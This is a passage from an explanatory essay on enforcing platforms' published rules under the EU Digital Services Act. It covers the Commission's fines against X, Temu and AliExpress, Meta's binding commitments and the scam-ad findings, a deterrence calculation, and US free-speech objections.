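Some of these commitments would be easier to enforce than others. OpenAI's statement that it intends to optimise answers for users and not for revenue describes the company's own conduct, so internal records could prove it false. A statement about how a model should answer is closer to a design goal, so one bad answer wouldn't make it deceptive. But a company that knew its model routinely did the opposite would be more open to a claim of deception.

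### The duty to apply one's own terms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to apply the rules they publish. Article 14(1) obliges them to describe their restrictions in clear and unambiguous language, and Article 14(2) to tell users about significant changes. Article 14(4) requires them to apply and enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the rights and interests of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression.

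Plaza can't avoid this duty by writing "at our sole discretion" in its terms, because the duty comes from the statute. The three adjectives cover different failures. An exception for high-spending partner agencies is hard to call objective. Leaving one reviewer with 10,000 reports is probably not diligent, and closing a shop's account over one mislabelled photo is probably not proportionate.

But Article 14(4) applies only to restrictions on users, so it wouldn't necessarily cover a promise such as "we show you what matters to you". It also doesn't specify how many mistakes a diligent platform may make. Quintais and colleagues ask whether Article 14 will curb the power of large platforms or merely make their existing practices look legitimate. They conclude that it could bring fundamental rights into disputes between users and platforms, provided regulators and courts interpret it in line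 with established human rights standards.

Article 37 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance with the DSA's duties, including Article 14. The auditor has a right to see relevant data and visit premises, which is much better access than most researchers get. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain what it will do about the recommendations. The platform chooses its own auditor, but the DSA bars it from tying the fee to the result or hiring an auditor that has recently sold it related services.

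None of the European Commission's three fines under the DSA so far is based on Article 14.

### X and the meaning of "verified"

The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned the promise X made with its blue checkmark. Before Elon Musk bought the company, the checkmark and the word "verified" meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account. X then gave the same badge to anonymous users who paid for a subscription.

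A committee of the US House of Representatives published the 183-page decision in January 2026, before the Commission did. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes its contents. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each application for verified status, which the Commission considered too short to check someone's identity. Users had to go through three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page to find out what the badge really meant. X also displayed replies from paying accounts more prominently. The Commission concluded that the badge violated Article 25 of the DSA, which prohibits deceptive design.

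The other two breaches concerned information that outsiders need in order to check what X does. X has to keep a public repository of its ads, but its search tool made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one, because the software checked for updates exactly 100 times and waited two seconds each time. A French research institute found that only 58% of the ads shown to a sample of users were in the repository. X had also rejected 95.8% of researchers' applications for its public data by May 2024.

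X responded to the first breach by changing the label. It now calls these users "Premium" in the European Economic Area. Its help page says that the checkmark doesn't mean X has verified anyone's ID, and that "It's business as usual." X made its stated rule match its practice by promising less. Users are less likely to trust an impostor with a "Premium" badge, but they still don't get the identity checks that the old label implied.

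The other two breaches required changes in conduct. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will improve the repository's search features and response times, and give eligible researchers free access to public data. It will also stop using its terms to prohibit these researchers from automatically collecting public posts (scraping). A board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in its audit measures. The Commission still accepted it in July 2026, with clarifications. X has six months to carry it out and then submit an outside audit.

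X is meanwhile challenging the fine in the EU's General Court.

### The fines against Temu and AliExpress

The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, records three fines under the DSA. Some legal overviews still describe Temu's fine as the largest because they predate July 2026.

| Company | Date | Fine | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 December 2025 | €120 million | Deceptive checkmark, poor ad repository, too little data for researchers |
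| Temu | 28 May 2026 | €200 million | Inadequate assessment of the risk from illegal products |
| AliExpress | 20 July 2026 | €550 million | Inadequate assessment and reduction of the same risk |

The AliExpress case comes closest to punishing a company for ignoring its own rule. AliExpress had a policy of penalising traders who sold illegal products, but according to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, it didn't enforce the policy, and penalised sellers kept trading. Illegal listings stayed up for weeks after someone flagged them. The Law Society Gazette's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026) adds that sellers could avoid product checks just by choosing the wrong category.

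The Commission treated this as a breach of Articles 34 and 35, which oblige the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The unenforced policy was evidence that AliExpress had failed to reduce the risk. AliExpress couldn't have avoided the fine by deleting the policy, because it would still have had to address illegal products. The Commission also objected that AliExpress hadn't realistically accounted for each moderator's workload, so staffing levels can become a legal issue.

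Temu may face a second penalty. In November 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings about how Temu sanctions traders, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). It found that Temu sanctions individual stores, so a trader who runs several can lose one and keep selling through the rest. It also found that traders can commit many serious violations before Temu suspends any store. A short public rule against illegal products would leave open whether to sanction the store or the trader, and how many violations lead to suspension.

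### Meta's commitments and the findings on scam ads

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission accepted commitments from Meta on how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The commitments are legally binding and Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

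Reporting illegal content on Facebook and Instagram used to take between 11 and 20 clicks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta will make the reporting tool accessible within two clicks, remove prompts that urge users to consult a lawyer first, and separate reports of illegal content from reports of breaches of its own terms. The Commission had provisionally found that users who appealed couldn't explain why or provide evidence. They will now get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. If Ana, the invented seller suspended over ticket resale, had two receipts showing that she sold at face value, she would need this option to submit them.

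When the Commission accepted similar commitments from AliExpress in 2025, it said that breaking them would itself breach the DSA and could lead to fines, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*. Meta has therefore turned some of its promises about procedure into legal duties. These duties require Meta to listen to complaints, but its decisions on them can still be wrong. A company that settles one issue can also still be liable for others. The Commission fined AliExpress over illegal products 13 months after accepting its commitments.

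Three days after accepting Meta's commitments, the Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to protect users from scam ads. It said it had found millions of deceptive ads, which EU users had seen billions of times. The tactics that Meta allegedly failed to examine closely enough include manipulated images of public figures who supposedly got rich from an investment, much like Harbour Yield's ad. According to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads*, Meta had named scam advertising as a risk in each of its first four yearly risk assessments, and the risk had stayed much the same. If the Commission is right about that, having to report yearly did little to change Meta's conduct.

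Meta "firmly" rejected the findings in a statement to the Associated Press, carried by WPXI. It said it had removed 159 million ads, a figure it has often cited, and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, stressed that the findings were preliminary. Meta can now see the Commission's evidence and reply in writing before any decision.

MLex's *Meta, TikTok, Google face EU complaints claiming failure to curb financial scams* (2026) reports that consumer groups flagged nearly 900 suspected scam ads to the three companies over about four months, and that the companies removed only 27%. The groups chose the ads themselves and may have misjudged some of them, but their error rate would have to be very high to explain why almost three-quarters stayed up.

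### When a fine is large enough to make a rule bind

Suppose a company cares only about money. Let *G* be what it gains by breaking a rule, *F* the fine if a regulator penalises it, and *p* the probability that this happens. It will obey the rule if

*p* × *F* > *G*, or equivalently *p* > *G* / *F*.

If the gain is larger than the fine, no probability is high enough, because even certain punishment leaves the company better off.

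Meta's staff made a similar comparison in internal documents that Reuters described. They expected regulatory fines of up to $1 billion. Scam ads in the category with higher legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which the staff thought would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. The documents also said that Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone disputed that this was Meta's policy.

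The DSA caps fines at 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was over $200 billion, so its maximum fine is about $12 billion. But the $7 billion a year from risky scam ads is also a worldwide figure, and the DSA applies only in the EU. If a fifth of that money comes from ads shown there, the EU share is $1.4 billion a year.

| Gain from the breach | Fine | Probability needed for the fine to deter |
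|---|---|---|
| $7 billion (one year, worldwide) | $1 billion (top of Meta's estimate) | No probability is enough |
| $1.4 billion (one year, EU) | $12 billion (DSA maximum) | 12% |
| $4.2 billion (three years, EU) | $12 billion (DSA maximum) | 35% |
| $1.4 billion (one year, EU) | $0.9 billion (same share of turnover as AliExpress) | No probability is enough |

Because the cap depends on worldwide turnover, it is large compared with what Meta could gain from scams in Europe alone. The fines so far have been much smaller. AliExpress's €550 million fine was less than 0.5% of the turnover of its parent company, Alibaba, which is about €120 billion (Eunews, 2026). The same share of Meta's revenue would be about $0.9 billion, close to what Meta's staff expected. The Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the DSA was new, and it can't keep using that reason.

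The table overstates Meta's gain in one respect, because Meta could sell some of the space used by scam ads to other advertisers. If they bought four-fifths of it at the same price, the EU gain would fall to $280 million a year. The probability of a $0.9 billion fine would then need to be about 31% to deter Meta. Extra checks on advertisers would add to the cost of complying, though, and raise the probability needed.

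Delay benefits the company. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and reached only preliminary findings 31 months later. At $1.4 billion a year, the EU gain over that period would be about $3.6 billion. The DSA partly corrects for this by allowing periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for companies that disobey a final decision. For Meta, that is about $27 million a day, or $10 billion a year. On these assumptions, defying a final order would be very expensive for Meta, but it might not lose money by waiting for one.

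The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and the possibility that managers want to obey the law. Meta says it fights scams because they hurt the people and businesses that use its services. If that motive is strong enough, the rule can bind the company even with a smaller fine or no fine.

### Whether binding rules become vaguer

If companies are liable for breaking specific promises, they have a reason to make fewer of them. A platform with a one-line rule and a clause reserving its discretion is harder to sue than one with forty pages of detailed rules. On this view, making stated rules binding punishes the most open companies and leaves users knowing less about how platforms will treat them.

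Companies can avoid being bound by changing what they promise, which is a serious problem for contract and deception law. *Barnes* showed companies how to avoid making a binding promise, and X changed a word instead of checking identities. Courts can sometimes interpret an ambiguous term against the company that wrote it, but they can do little when the company leaves the term out.

The objection that binding rules would encourage platforms to write vaguer ones is weaker in the EU. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish their restrictions clearly, so a platform that replaced its rules with "we may remove anything" would risk breaching that duty. Its duty to reduce risks would apply whatever it had promised. Platforms also need detailed rules to attract advertisers and sellers. A company could still write rules that satisfy a regulator but leave its managers discretion,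 particularly on subjects like glorifying violence, where precise wording is difficult.

### The free-speech objection

The Trump administration and much of the US technology industry call the DSA a tool of censorship. In September 2026, the US Justice Department asked to join X's court case on the company's side, as Gulf News' *US seeks to join Musk's fight against EU fine* reports. The department accused the Commission of trying to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that the EU has a right to make laws to protect its citizens and that it has plenty of evidence for the court to consider.

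The Commission fined X for a misleading badge, a poor ad database and obstacles to research. None of these findings required X to remove anyone's post, so "censorship" is an inaccurate description of the decision. Alaphilippe (2026) argues in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission should have published the decision promptly to rebut claims of censorship. Instead, American politicians who opposed the fine published it first.

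A better version of the objection concerns Article 14 itself. Suppose Plaza bans insults that are legal. A government that couldn't outlaw those insults could still fine Plaza for failing to enforce its ban diligently, and so suppress lawful speech indirectly. Plaza could repeal the ban, but a company under investigation may think it safer to remove more. The requirement to be proportionate and respect free expression gives speakers an argument against excessive removals. Whether it protects them in practice will depend on whether regulators pursue platforms as readily for removing too much as for removing too little. The three fines so far offer little help in judging this, since two concern illegal products and the other concerns transparency.

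A duty like Article 14 would face a further obstacle in the United States. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers a platform's choices about which posts to include and how to arrange them. A Florida law at issue in the case required large platforms to apply their moderation standards consistently. An appeals court had found that requirement probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a fuller analysis without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

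The First Amendment is much less of an obstacle to enforcing a promise that a company chose to make. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers promised a source anonymity, then named him, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment didn't prevent him from claiming damages, because the law on broken promises applies to everyone and the newspapers had accepted the restriction themselves. By the same reasoning, an American court could hold Plaza to "we reject fraudulent ads" without telling it what its rules should be, if Plaza had left that sentence in its terms.
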